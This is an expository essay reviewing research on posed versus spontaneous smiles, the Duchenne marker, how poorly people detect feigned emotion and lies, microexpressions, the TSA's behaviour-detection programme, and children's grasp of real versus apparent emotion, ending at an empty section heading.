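Whether a smile is spontaneous, whether it is felt and whether it is sincere are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A man holding his hand in ice water may find himself smiling despite the pain, so his smile is spontaneous but not happy. A bride who smiles because the photographer tells her to is smiling deliberately, but she is happy and wants the picture to show it, so her smile is also felt and sincere. A shop assistant's polite smile deceives nobody if she and the customer both take it as a greeting, and she may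 like the customer anyway. Rychlowska and colleagues (2017) call smiles like hers "affiliative", because they communicate approachability, acknowledgement or appeasement, and call smiles of enjoyment "reward" smiles.

Ekman and Friesen's 1982 definition of a false smile combines three of these contrasts. Under this definition, which *Smiles When Lying* (Ekman and two colleagues, 1988) quotes, a person makes a false smile deliberately, to convince someone else that she feels a positive emotion when she doesn't. The definition covers both simulation, which Ekman and Friesen call a "phony" smile, and masking. The bride's smile is posed but not false in this sense, so experiments in which people smile on request do not directly test whether anyone can spot a false smile.

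### The Duchenne hypothesis

The French anatomist Duchenne de Boulogne studied expressions by using electric currents to contract individual facial muscles. In 1862 he reported that the muscle around the eye joins in smiles of spontaneous enjoyment but not in posed ones. The modern hypothesis makes two claims:

1. People raise their cheeks (AU6) when they smile from enjoyment, and seldom do so in other smiles.
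2. Most people find it hard to raise their cheeks at will.

The claim about control explains why eye crinkling should still indicate enjoyment when people have a reason to pretend. If anyone could crinkle their eyes on purpose, the marker might still distinguish genuine from posed smiles on ordinary occasions, but it would not identify a guest who was smiling only to be polite.

Ekman and Friesen revived the idea but counted only the outer part of the eye muscle, because they had found that most people can deliberately tighten the inner part but not the outer. Frank and Ekman (1993) called tightening of the outer part the most reliable, robust and diagnostic marker of an enjoyment smile. According to *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), they thought only about 20 per cent of people could control it.

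The main evidence linking the marker to enjoyment came from showing people films. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman, Davidson and Friesen recorded the faces and brain activity of people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles were more frequent during the pleasant films and, unlike other smiles, were related both to the positive emotions people reported and to differences in activity between the two sides of the brain. The 1988 study came closer to everyday masking. Participants either described pleasant feelings frankly or claimed to be enjoying themselves while feeling strong negative emotions. Frank, Ekman and Friesen report in *Behavioral Markers and Recognizability of the Smile of Enjoyment* (1993) that total smiling did not differ between the two interviews, but Duchenne smiles were more common in the honest one.

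In their first study, Frank and colleagues took two smiles from each of 44 women who were watching pleasant films, one with the marker and one without. The marked smiles varied less in length and were smoother, meaning that those that took longer to form also took longer to fade. But the researchers defined an "enjoyment smile" as a smile with the marker, so the comparison cannot show that the marker indicates enjoyment. According to a footnote, the marked smiles were also much stronger, averaging 3.07 on a five-point scale compared with 1.77 for the unmarked ones, so the women's cheeks may have risen simply because they were smiling more broadly.

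### Raising the cheeks on purpose

*Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?* (Krumhuber and Manstead, 2009) compared smiles at amusing material with smiles posed on instruction, and found similar amounts of Duchenne smiling in both. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures as 70 per cent of the spontaneous smiles and 83 per cent of the posed ones.

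Sarah Gunnery and colleagues asked 96 students to act out scenes on camera. *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that 31 per cent of the smiles were Duchenne smiles when the students acted real pleasure, such as at a good exam grade, and 24 per cent were when they acted false pleasure, such as at an unwanted gift. When the students saw a photograph of a Duchenne smile, 71 per cent could copy it. Most could therefore raise their cheeks at will, but they often didn't without an example to copy. The same students tended to produce Duchenne smiles across the tasks, and they said they also put on expressions in daily life. A guest with this skill would fool a host who watched his eyes. However, the students had no real emotion to hide, and Jarrett points out that a Duchenne smile may be harder to make while feeling distressed.

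People may not need any special skill to produce the Duchenne marker, raised cheeks, if they smile broadly enough. In a study by Gosselin and colleagues, participants tried to move one part of the face at a time. Many who meant to raise only their lip corners also raised their cheeks, and they were more likely to do so the harder they smiled. In *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker*, Etcoff, Stock and colleagues (2021) analysed photographs of 32 people asked for their biggest natural smile, and 97 per cent had raised their cheeks. All of these people had pronounced crow's feet, so they may not be typical. Even so, the old estimate that one person in five can produce the marker at will is much too low.

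### Broad smiles and raised cheeks

Girard, Shandar and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (2019), tested whether the eyes indicate anything about a person's enjoyment that the breadth of the smile does not. They analysed 751 spontaneous smiles from 136 people as they heard a joke, improvised a silly song, had darts thrown near their heads, and held a hand in ice water. After each task, participants rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt. Trained coders scored the strength of AU6 and AU12 in every frame.

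The researchers first predicted amusement from the face. With all measures in standard deviations, and leaving out a constant and a small adjustment for sex, their estimate was:

amusement ≈ 0.08 AU6 + 0.25 AU12 + 0.07 (AU6 × AU12)

The coefficient for AU6 was 0.22 without AU12. Accounting for AU12, the strength of the smile, reduced it by 64 per cent to 0.08 (95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.17). The last term means that the eyes matter more in broad smiles. The coefficient for AU6 is 0.15 when a smile is one standard deviation stronger than average, but only 0.01 when it is one standard deviation weaker, so looking at the eyes may be of little help in checking a faint, polite smile.

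A second model predicted cheek-raising from both amusement and the strength of the smile (AU12). Smile strength had a coefficient of 0.63, while amusement had a coefficient of 0.05, down from 0.24 when smile strength was left out. So how far the cheeks rose depended mostly on how broadly the person was smiling.

Raised cheeks are still related to enjoyment, because amused people smile more broadly and broad smiles raise the cheeks. But an observer who has already seen how broad a smile is will learn little more from the eyes. Even the breadth of the smile was only weakly correlated with amusement, at 0.28, compared with 0.21 for cheek-raising. These correlations imply that the two movements together account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in amusement. The first model explained 30 per cent, but most of that presumably comes from its allowance for differences between participants.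 Having only one rating per task may also have weakened the correlations, because a nervous smile and an amused one during the same task had the same score.

Infants are too young to fake a smile for politeness. In *Darwin's Duchenne*, Mattson, Cohn and colleagues (2013) filmed 12 six-month-olds while a parent played with them and then while the parent kept a blank, unresponsive face. The infants constricted their eyes in 64 per cent of their smiling during play and 34 per cent during the blank face. The pattern reversed for crying, with constricted eyes in 36 per cent of cry-faces during play and 70 per cent during the blank face. In online videos of 24 other infants receiving injections, 87 per cent of cry-faces included constricted eyes. Both smiles and cry-faces were stronger when the eyes were constricted. Mattson and colleagues conclude that eye constriction marks the intensity of an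 emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant. If so, the rest of the face has to show whether the emotion is pleasant, and a masking smile can combine the mouth of one emotion with the eyes of another.

Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) returned to the 751 smiles in a second paper, also called *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*. They found weak support or none for most published hypotheses about the marker. The marker gave some information about positive emotion, but that information was unspecific, depended heavily on the situation, and mostly duplicated what other features of the smile showed. Spice (2021) writes in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* that 90 per cent of smiles had the marker when people reported positive emotion, and 80 per cent when they reported none.

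These match the figures for the polite guest, from whose smiles the host could learn almost nothing. The table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to several studies, assuming that an observer initially considers the two kinds of smile equally likely.

| Study | Smiles compared | Share with marker | Probability of the first kind, if marker present | Probability of the first kind, if marker absent |
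|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumhuber and Manstead | Spontaneous or posed | 70% or 83% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Gunnery and colleagues | Acting real pleasure or acting false pleasure | 31% or 24% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Girard and colleagues | Positive emotion reported or not | 90% or 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Spontaneous or posed | 92.5% or 17.5% | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The last row is the best recent evidence in the marker's favour. Ruan and colleagues found the marker in 37 of 40 spontaneous smiles but only 7 of 40 posed ones. Smile strength does not explain the difference, since the averages were nearly the same, at 4.13 and 3.93 out of 5. The researchers chose the 80 clips from a much larger collection and did not count very slight cheek movements, which may have helped to separate the groups. But the result shows that the marker can work well for some sets of smiles. An observer, however,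 doesn't know in advance whether the smile in front of her belongs to such a set.

### What observers see in the eyes

People trust the Duchenne marker, raised cheeks, more than they should. In the 2021 study by Girard and colleagues, observers who watched the videos thought people with raised cheeks felt more positive emotion, even after accounting for other features of the smile. *Observers Perceive the Duchenne Marker as Signaling Only Intensity for Sad Expressions* (Miller, Krumhuber and Dawel, 2022) also reports that smiles with the marker looked more genuine, and that how happy they looked did not fully explain this. Sad faces with the marker looked sadder but no more sincere.

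Etcoff and colleagues isolated the effect with botulinum toxin, which paralyses muscles. Thirty-two patients posed a smile before treatment for crow's feet and again about a month later. The treatment reduced the share with raised cheeks from 97 to 19 per cent but did not change the strength of the smile. When 393 people rated the photographs, the treated smiles looked less felt (by 0.30, from 5.32 on a ten-point scale) and less spontaneous (by 0.25, from 4.01), and the person seemed less happy (by 0.11, from 4.44 on an eight-point scale). These effects are small, perhaps because the smiles were so broad. All the smiles were posed, so raters who thought the untreated ones more spontaneous were wrong. Anyone who relies on the eyes will also misjudge treated people, who have lost the marker although what they enjoy has not changed.

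Observers use other cues as well. Frank and colleagues asked students to pick out Duchenne smiles from other smiles of equal strength. The students chose correctly 74 per cent of the time when they saw both smiles by the same woman, but only 56 per cent when they judged one smile alone, as people usually have to in everyday life. Krumhuber and Manstead found that the Duchenne marker predicted observers' judgements less well than asymmetry, the time a smile stayed at its peak, and unhappy movements elsewhere in the face. The marker made a significant difference only when observers saw still pictures or just the upper face.

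### A dispute over honest signals

In *Duchenne smiles as honest signals of chronic positive mood* (2021), Sheldon, Corcoran and Sheldon defended the Duchenne smile as a reliable sign of positive emotion, of how strong that emotion is, and of frequent good moods. Mike Corcoran later suggested that such a smile may therefore help people choose whom to cooperate with.

Krumhuber and Kappas replied to Sheldon and colleagues in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* (2022). They re-examined the studies cited for each claim and judged most of them inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. They wrote that no empirical article unanimously supports the idea that Duchenne smiles function "solely as indicators of felt positive affect". They proposed that researchers study how these smiles affect other people instead of what the smiles express.

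Sheldon and colleagues do not need to show that the smile occurs "solely" with the emotion, because a sign can be reliable if it is much more common when the emotion is present than when it is absent. But the difference between 90 and 80 per cent is too small to meet even that standard, so Krumhuber and Kappas have the better case on whether the smile reveals a current emotion.

Whether a Duchenne smile reveals a lasting mood is a separate question. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study of baseball players' photographs in a 1952 yearbook, in which players with Duchenne smiles were half as likely to die in any given year as those who had not smiled. Players usually know they are being photographed, so any link between their smiles and their lives need not depend on the smiles being spontaneous. If cheerful people raise their cheeks more often, the marker is also less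 useful for inverse appraisal. For example, a host who sees a habitually cheerful guest crinkle his eyes while eating the fish learns about his temperament rather than about the fish.

### Timing and symmetry

Ekman and Friesen also predicted that enjoyment smiles would be smooth and symmetrical and would last between half a second and four seconds. Guo and colleagues used software to track the lip corners in 1,240 videos of 400 people. The spontaneous smiles were reactions to funny clips. For the posed ones, people watched a sample smile and then tried to look as if they were really enjoying themselves. The averages, as Ruan and colleagues report them, were:

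| Phase of the smile | Spontaneous | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Forming | 1.16 s | 0.63 s |
| Holding at its peak | 2.60 s | 1.66 s |
| Fading | 1.23 s | 0.79 s |
| Whole smile | 5.00 s | 3.09 s |

The spontaneous smiles were therefore too long, on average, for Ekman and Friesen's rule, while the posed ones fitted it. The difference in length may reflect the task, since the funny clips lasted about five minutes and people had no reason to hold a posed smile. Speed is a more promising cue. *The portrait of Dorian Gray* (2025) also found, in two experiments, that the mouth widened faster and further in posed smiles. The eyebrows moved further from their resting position too, which may mean that people have some deliberate control over the upper face.

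Symmetry is less useful for telling posed smiles from genuine ones. An early study by Ekman and colleagues found that 96 per cent of smiles at an amusing film were symmetrical, but several later studies that measured movement by computer found no difference in symmetry between spontaneous and posed smiles. Guo and colleagues found that the two sides of the mouth started moving at more nearly the same time in spontaneous smiles than in posed ones, but that their movements then matched less well.

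Observers can learn to use timing. Ruan and colleagues told half of their 68 students that genuine smiles form, hold and fade more slowly, and the other half that genuine smiles crinkle the eyes. The students had judged 66 per cent of the clips correctly before this advice. Afterwards, those told about timing got 78 per cent right, and those told about the eyes got 61 per cent. But the clips came from the same collection in which Guo and colleagues had found the differences in timing, so the advice suited these videos. Raised cheeks could have been a better guide. Someone who detected them as well as the trained coders, and relied on nothing else, would have judged 70 of the 80 clips correctly, or 87.5 per cent, but the students apparently couldn't see the movement well enough.

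Slow timing might also be easy to fake. Krumhuber and Kappas showed in *Moving Smiles* (2005) that people's ratings of computer-generated smiles changed steadily as each phase lengthened, so someone who learned the right timing could probably look more genuine. The people who posed for these videos had only a sample smile to copy, and nothing depended on whether they succeeded.

### What algorithms learn

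Software can measure small movements that students miss. Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, who created the collection of 1,240 videos, trained a classifier to separate its spontaneous smiles from its posed ones. Guo and colleagues write that the classifier used 25 kinds of measurement from the eyes, cheeks and mouth, including duration, speed, acceleration and the difference between left and right, and that many of these are difficult to explain psychologically. The classifier can therefore combine the eyes with timing without depending on either alone, but its success does not explain why the two kinds of smile differ.

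More importantly, such a classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. In this collection, one group was watching comedy and the other had been told to smile. Nobody was hiding disgust, greeting a customer or smiling through pain. A high score on these videos would be good evidence that the software can distinguish smiles at comedy from smiles on request, but would not show that it can distinguish felt smiles from unfelt ones, or sincere smiles from deceptive ones.

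Better training data would be hard to obtain. *Faking It Isn't Making It* recommends that researchers use more spontaneous expressions and more recordings from everyday life, which include polite smiles and masked emotions. But it acknowledges that researchers often don't know what the people in everyday recordings are feeling. They could ask them afterwards, but Ekman's doubts about questionnaires would apply to their answers too.

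Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished posed from spontaneous smiles could mislead someone who used it to infer enjoyment. It would correctly label the bride's smile as posed and the smile of the man with his hand in ice water as spontaneous, but anyone who took those labels to mean "unhappy" and "happy" would be wrong about both people.

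## How well people detect feigned emotion

Observers without software have to judge for themselves whether someone feels the emotion he displays. This is different from naming the emotion or detecting a lie. Suppose a widower weeps at his wife's funeral. A guest who says he looks sad has named the emotion, and she would say the same if he were acting and felt no grief. If he also tells her that he was at home on the night his wife died, he could be lying and still grieve for his wife, or be telling the truth while forcing himself to cry.

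### Accuracy, bias and base rates

Research on lies provides the best average for comparison. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged in real time, without special aids or training, whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

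Because of this bias, a judge's accuracy depends on how many people are lying. A typical judge would be right 61 per cent of the time if everyone were honest and 47 per cent if everyone were lying, even with the same skill.

The likelihood that an accusation is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of people who are feigning. Suppose a charity interviews 10,000 people who say they are grieving, and 200 of them feel no grief. Each interviewer in the table flags anyone whose grief looks feigned. The average interviewer does as well as Bond and DePaulo's judges. The suspicious and trusting interviewers have the same ability, but the suspicious one needs less evidence to flag someone and the trusting one needs more. The skilled interviewer correctly judges 90 per cent of the people who are grieving and 90 per cent of those who are not.

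| Interviewer | Feigners flagged (of 200) | Mourners flagged (of 9,800) | Share of those flagged who are feigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 94 (47%) | 3,822 (39%) | 2.4% |
| Suspicious | 132 (66%) | 5,782 (59%) | 2.2% |
| Trusting | 28 (14%) | 980 (10%) | 2.8% |
| Skilled | 180 (90%) | 980 (10%) | 15.5% |

When the average interviewer flags someone, the probability that he is feigning rises only from 2 per cent to 2.4 per cent. If she becomes more suspicious, she catches 38 more feigners but wrongly flags 1,960 more mourners. Even among the people the skilled interviewer flags, 84 per cent are mourners, because mourners far outnumber feigners. An interviewer who never flagged anyone would be right 98 per cent of the time but catch no feigners, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone detects feigning.

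### Faked sadness, fear and pain

In experiments, people have detected feigned emotion about as accurately as they detect lies on average. In Porter and ten Brinke's *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), participants looked at disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures and reacted to each one either sincerely or deceptively, by simulating, neutralising or masking an emotion. Untrained observers did only slightly better than chance at telling which reactions were deceptive.

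In 2012, Porter, ten Brinke and Wallace ran a similar experiment with 1,711 expressions, using pictures that aroused weaker or stronger emotions. Observers did no better than chance at detecting feigned emotion. Burgoon (2018) notes in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* that the observers failed with sadness, fear and disgust, all of which people associate with lying.

People are little better at detecting feigned pain. Bartlett and colleagues (2014) filmed volunteers with an arm in ice water, and again as they pretended to be in pain with the arm in warm water. Observers correctly judged whether the pain was real about 52 per cent of the time, and about 55 per cent after practice with feedback.

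The people who faked these emotions had little to lose if they failed. The stakes were much higher in the televised pleas that ten Brinke and Porter (2012) analysed in *Cry Me a River*. The 78 pleaders were asking the public to help find a missing relative, and about half had killed that relative. As Burgoon describes the results, honest pleaders more often contracted the muscles that draw the brows together and pull down the corners of the mouth. The killers more often raised their foreheads in what looked like failed attempts at sadness, and also showed slight smiles.

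An observer who knew about these differences might do better than chance when the stakes are high. However, the findings come from a detailed analysis of the recordings, so they don't show how well ordinary viewers would judge the pleas. The study also cannot establish what the killers felt. Their convictions showed that they had lied about the disappearance, but a man who killed his wife in a rage may still feel real grief while making a false plea.

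### Are a few people exceptionally good?

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman argue that average scores hide some people who are talented at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, they found that a minority of psychotherapists quickly detected lies about feelings, while insightful police officers detected lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo reanalysed 142 laboratory studies with 19,801 judges and concluded instead that people's real ability to detect lies hardly varies. Their method estimates how much scores would vary if the test were infinitely long.

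Short tests produce many high scores by luck. If 10,000 people each have a 54 per cent chance of judging any clip correctly, about 200 of them will get at least nine out of ten right. Only about four of those 200 will do so again on another ten clips. O'Sullivan replies that large differences appear when researchers choose their subjects appropriately. This is reasonable if they choose a group in advance, such as psychotherapists, but not if they select people for their high scores without retesting them on new clips.

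Knowing someone's motives seems to help people detect deception much more than talent does. For *Overlooking the Obvious* (2013), Bond, Howard and colleagues devised an incentive that predicted who would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive and saw how the speakers behaved detected lies almost perfectly. A further experiment showed that the speakers' behaviour had not revealed who was lying. Outside a laboratory, motives seldom distinguish sincere people from insincere ones so clearly. For example, a widower who inherits a fortune may still be grieving.

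### The microexpression hypothesis

Observers might also fail because the best evidence appears too briefly for them to notice. In *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) trace this idea to the 1960s, when Haggard and Isaacs slowed down recordings of psychotherapy patients. They saw expressions that lasted a fraction of a second and took them to reveal what the patients were suppressing. Ekman and Friesen included such expressions in their theory of leakage.

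The theory relies on an idea of Darwin's, now known as the inhibition hypothesis, which ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) defend. Under this hypothesis, people cannot completely hold back some facial movements when they feel an emotion, and cannot make certain movements at will when they don't feel it.

Ekman and Friesen tested whether observers could detect concealed emotion in nursing students. In one interview, each student watched a pleasant film and truthfully described her reactions. In the other, she watched a film of amputations and severe burns and tried to hide her distress while the interviewer asked challenging questions, such as whether she was telling the truth. Untrained observers who watched clips could not tell the honest interviews from the dishonest ones.

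Ekman and Friesen proposed the idea of microexpressions in 1969, five years before they published this study, although Patterson and colleagues complain that they brought it in after the fact to explain the results. The experiment was a poor test of the idea because in the dishonest interview the students saw a much more upsetting film and faced hostile questions. Either could have changed their faces even if they had hidden nothing.

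Porter and ten Brinke's 2008 experiment was a better test because it compared sincere and deceptive reactions to the same kinds of pictures. They examined 104,550 video frames for microexpressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Only 2 per cent of the 697 expressions contained one, and about 22 per cent of participants showed at least one. Each appeared in only the upper or only the lower face. In the 2012 experiment, 25 per cent of participants showed partial microexpressions, and again nobody showed a complete one.

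Longer-lasting leakage was more common than microexpressions. Every participant in the 2008 experiment showed at least one expression that did not fit the intended display, and these inconsistencies lasted too long to meet the usual definition of a microexpression. They were more frequent when people masked an emotion than when they reacted sincerely. In the 2012 study, strong emotions leaked more than weak ones, and fear leaked most. These results support Darwin's view that people cannot hide everything, but they also suggest that microexpressions are a small part of what people fail to hide.

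Microexpressions also occur in sincere displays. Ten Brinke and Porter found six among the deceptive pleaders and eight among the honest ones. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) describes a similar result for remorse, in which microexpressions appeared in fewer than 20 per cent of participants' accounts and did not distinguish genuine remorse from feigned.

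Matsumoto and Hwang's own experiment is more favourable to the hypothesis. They filmed screening interviews in a mock crime, in which some participants lied about their intention to commit a malicious act. Negative expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds distinguished liars from truth-tellers. These limits are at least twice the 0.2 seconds that Porter and ten Brinke used. Matsumoto and Hwang also tried several limits, which makes it more likely that one would show a difference by chance.

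### Learning to see microexpressions

Iwasaki and Noguchi (2016), in *Hiding true emotions*, found that a mouth movement such as a smile could stop viewers from noticing a brief change in the eyes just before it, even when the viewers gave the eyes their full attention. A guest who smiles immediately after tasting a dish may therefore hide a brief look of disgust that came first.

The Paul Ekman Group's *Micro Expressions Training Tool* is a course of about 75 minutes that the company recommends to police and security staff who need to detect deception. To test whether the tool improved lie detection, Jordan and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to the real training, a bogus course or no training. Those who received the real training were no better at detecting lies than the others.

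Burgoon's critique suggests why such training could fail even if it taught people to see every microexpression. She argues that the method works only if all of the following are true:

- Lying produces negative emotions.
- Those emotions produce outward expressions, including microexpressions.
- People cannot control their microexpressions.
- Microexpressions are reliable signs of deception.
- They occur often enough for observers to detect them.
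- Observers who detect them can tell lies from truths.

She finds problems with each of the six claims. For example, liars may feel relief or delight instead of guilt, or no particular emotion if little is at stake. Her argument is strong because the method works only if all six are true. If microexpressions are as rare as the experiments suggest, a trained observer will miss most liars even if the other five claims are true.

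Defenders of leakage theory, including Ekman, reply that the theory concerns lies with serious consequences, as *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* explains. This is a fair objection to experiments in which people hide their reactions to pictures. But it does not explain the televised pleas, in which the killers risked prison but showed no more microexpressions than the honest pleaders.

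Burgoon proposes that observers look for a lack of movement instead. In one experiment she cites, guilty participants showed less variation in disgust, fear, sadness and surprise than innocent ones when answering questions about the crime. Researchers don't yet know whether this stiffness comes from fear, mental effort or deliberate control. An observer would also have to know how expressive the person usually is.

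### Behaviour detection at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to detect dangerous passengers from their behaviour through its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. By 2012, the programme had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit for Congress, put the programme's cost since 2007 at about $900 million.

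TSA trained the officers to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and related states. They watched each passenger for less than 30 seconds on average and added up points for the signs they saw. A passenger who reached the threshold was searched while the officers chatted to him and looked for more signs. If he scored enough further points, or if they found something like a forged document, they called the police.

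At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for this extra screening. They referred about 8,700 of those passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of everyone sent for screening. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Terrorism was not a separate category, and TSA officials told GAO that they rarely learned the outcome of cases they passed to other agencies.

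A low arrest rate does not by itself show that SPOT failed. If only one passenger in a million were dangerous, a method that found one in every few hundred people it selected would be remarkable. It is more useful to compare SPOT with random selection. A 2011 government study did this and reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on how the study defined "high-risk".

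GAO found serious flaws in this study. The officers knew which passengers came from the random group, so they may have searched them less carefully. Passengers selected for their behaviour started with more points, which made both a call to the police and an arrest more likely. At one airport, officers chose "random" passengers by calling out a number such as seven and stopping the seventh person. The true share of high-risk passengers remained unknown.

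The officers also used the signs inconsistently. Their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. Most of the variation that GAO could explain depended on the airport, and some of it may reflect real differences between passengers. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently.

An officer who recognised fear perfectly would still have to guess its cause. A passenger may fear flying, missing a connection or the officers themselves. Ekman calls the mistake of treating an honest person's fear as a sign of lying the Othello error. An officer may also be reacting to a passenger's appearance. GAO describes a small study of a similar programme abroad, in which passengers whom staff selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questioning. The difference disappeared when researchers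 compared the selected passengers with people who had similar physical attributes, and the researchers attributed the original result more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding until there was better evidence. TSA nevertheless ended SPOT as a standalone programme in the 2017 fiscal year and began moving its officers into ordinary screening, as GAO later recorded. TSA also cut the list of signs from 94 to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence, and they supported eight of the 36 signs. The other 28 might still be useful, but TSA had no sound basis for stopping passengers because of them.

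### Software for recognising microexpressions

Researchers hoped that computers could find facial movements that people miss. A 2013 report by the research organisation RAND, which GAO discusses, said that frame-by-frame analysis could link microexpressions to deception but took too long to use at a checkpoint. Software can cut much of that time, but it has to learn from recordings in which someone has already labelled the movements.

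Researchers still often use CASME II, a 2014 dataset of about 250 microexpressions from 26 people. The participants watched emotional film clips while trying to suppress their facial expressions. Coders labelled the brief movements they failed to suppress, using action units, the film's content and what the participants said they had felt.

High scores on such a dataset show that software can sort brief movements into the coders' categories. They do not show that it can find a microexpression in ordinary video, because researchers often cut the recordings so that each clip contains one. They also do not show that it can detect feigned emotion. The participants were suppressing reactions to a film, not displaying grief or pain they didn't feel, and the dataset has no comparison group of people who were free to react.

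Software may do better when it analyses a whole display. Bartlett and colleagues trained a system that separated real from faked pain in their ice-water videos with 85 per cent accuracy. One useful clue was that people who faked pain opened their mouths too regularly. But Burgoon reports that a system that measured face and head movements in an experiment on concealed knowledge was less than 56 per cent accurate.

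Even if people recognized microexpressions better, they would still have to decide what the expressions mean. Software that detected every microexpression in the televised pleas would have found 14, eight of them from people who were telling the truth.

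## How children come to separate real from apparent emotion

Adults are poor at spotting feigned emotion, but they know that people feign it. Children have to learn this, as well as how to put on a polite face themselves and how to work out why someone else would. Psychologists test these abilities separately, and the results suggest that many children can mask their emotions years before they can explain why people do it.

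### Presents that nobody wants

In the 1980s, the psychologists Carolyn Saarni and Pamela Cole studied how children react to presents they don't want. *Children's spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes* (Visser, Krahmer and Swerts, 2015) describes the usual form of this disappointing-gift task. A child rates some toys and books, then receives two wrapped boxes, one with her favourite item and one with her least favourite, while a camera records her face.

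Saarni (1984) compared children in the first, third and fifth grades, who were roughly six to ten years old. The older children smiled more, even at an unwanted present, while the younger ones let some disappointment show. According to *What do you really think?* (Wu and Schulz, 2017), Cole (1986) found that even three- and four-year-olds held back negative reactions in front of the giver. Some three-year-olds were also polite in words, telling an experimenter with lipstick on her nose that she looked okay when she asked.

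A child who smiles at a bad present may not be masking disappointment. *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* (Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues, 2016) cites a study by Josephs in which preschoolers smiled more at an undesirable present when the experimenter was in the room than when they unwrapped it alone. But in the paper's own experiment, Dutch and Chinese eight-year-olds who played a guessing game with a friend showed more Duchenne smiles than those who played alone, although they had no gift-giver to be polite to. Company can make children smile more, as it does adults, so a test for masking should compare smiles at a bad present with smiles at a good one, just as Friesen's experiment needed a pleasant film for comparison.

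Visser and colleagues made a similar comparison with 86 Dutch children aged 8 and 11. Each child played a game against either a computer or another child, then received a large first prize or a small consolation prize. Adults who watched silent recordings thought first-prize winners looked happier when they had played against another child, but saw no such increase in children who received the consolation prize. This seems to count against masking, but the children who received the consolation prize after playing another child had a rival who got something better, and envy may have cancelled out any politeness. After the two children made eye contact, the 8-year-olds looked less happy and the 11-year-olds looked happier.

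### Stories about hidden feelings

Understanding that someone else is hiding an emotion is a different task from hiding one's own. Harris, Donnelly, Guz and Pitt-Watson tested this understanding in two experiments in *The distinction between real and apparent emotion* (1986). They told children stories about characters who had a reason to hide an emotion, then asked how each character really felt and how he or she would look. Four-year-olds had only a limited grasp of the difference. Between the ages of six and ten, children got better at making and explaining it.

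*Language and Hidden Emotion Understanding in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children* (2025) reports that most children understand from about age four that people can pretend to have emotions, but still struggle to say explicitly that the outward emotion differs from the inner one. Voltmer and von Salisch (2022) write in *The Adaptive Test of Emotion Knowledge for 3-to 9-Year-Olds* that younger children usually notice the difference only when someone points it out. From about six, many recognise it without a prompt.

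The age at which children seem to tell real from apparent emotion depends heavily on how much the story tells them. Wu and Schulz describe a story from a 1997 study of preschoolers, in which Michelle is sleeping at her cousin's house and has forgotten her teddy bear. The experimenter tells the child that Michelle is sad, that she doesn't want her cousin to see this, and that her cousin would call her a baby. The child can then predict that Michelle will try not to look sad by doing little more than repeating what the experimenter said.

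Gnepp and Hess (1986) told first, third, fifth and tenth graders much sparser stories, which described an event and the character's feelings but did not mention any wish to hide them. Children did not predict polite lies until the third grade, and even the tenth graders often failed to predict that the character would control her face. Wu and Schulz point out that such a story leaves open whether the character wants to be polite, so a child who predicts an honest frown may not have misunderstood anything. Children's actual understanding probably falls between what they show with detailed stories and what they show with sparse ones.

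### Why the mask comes first

Even allowing for these problems, the gap is wide. Three-year-olds can hold back a grimace in front of someone who has given them a gift, while teenagers may not predict that a character will do the same.

One likely reason is that a child can learn politeness as a habit, smiling and saying thank you when her parents prompt her, without knowing why it works. She also knows how she feels about the present, whereas an observer has to infer it. A child in a story study also has to follow the story and answer questions about it. Voltmer and von Salisch cite correlations of 0.40 to 0.66 between young children's vocabulary and their knowledge of emotions, so some children who fail the task may understand more than they can express.

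*Children's Understanding of the Distinction Between Real and Apparent Emotions* tested whether four-year-olds could learn this distinction from lessons. Some children experienced how a facial expression can differ from a feeling, while others learned about motives for hiding pleasure. Both groups improved modestly compared with untrained children. Practice at making faces that don't match their feelings may therefore help children understand when other people are hiding their emotions, but it is not enough by itself.

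### What is general and what is local

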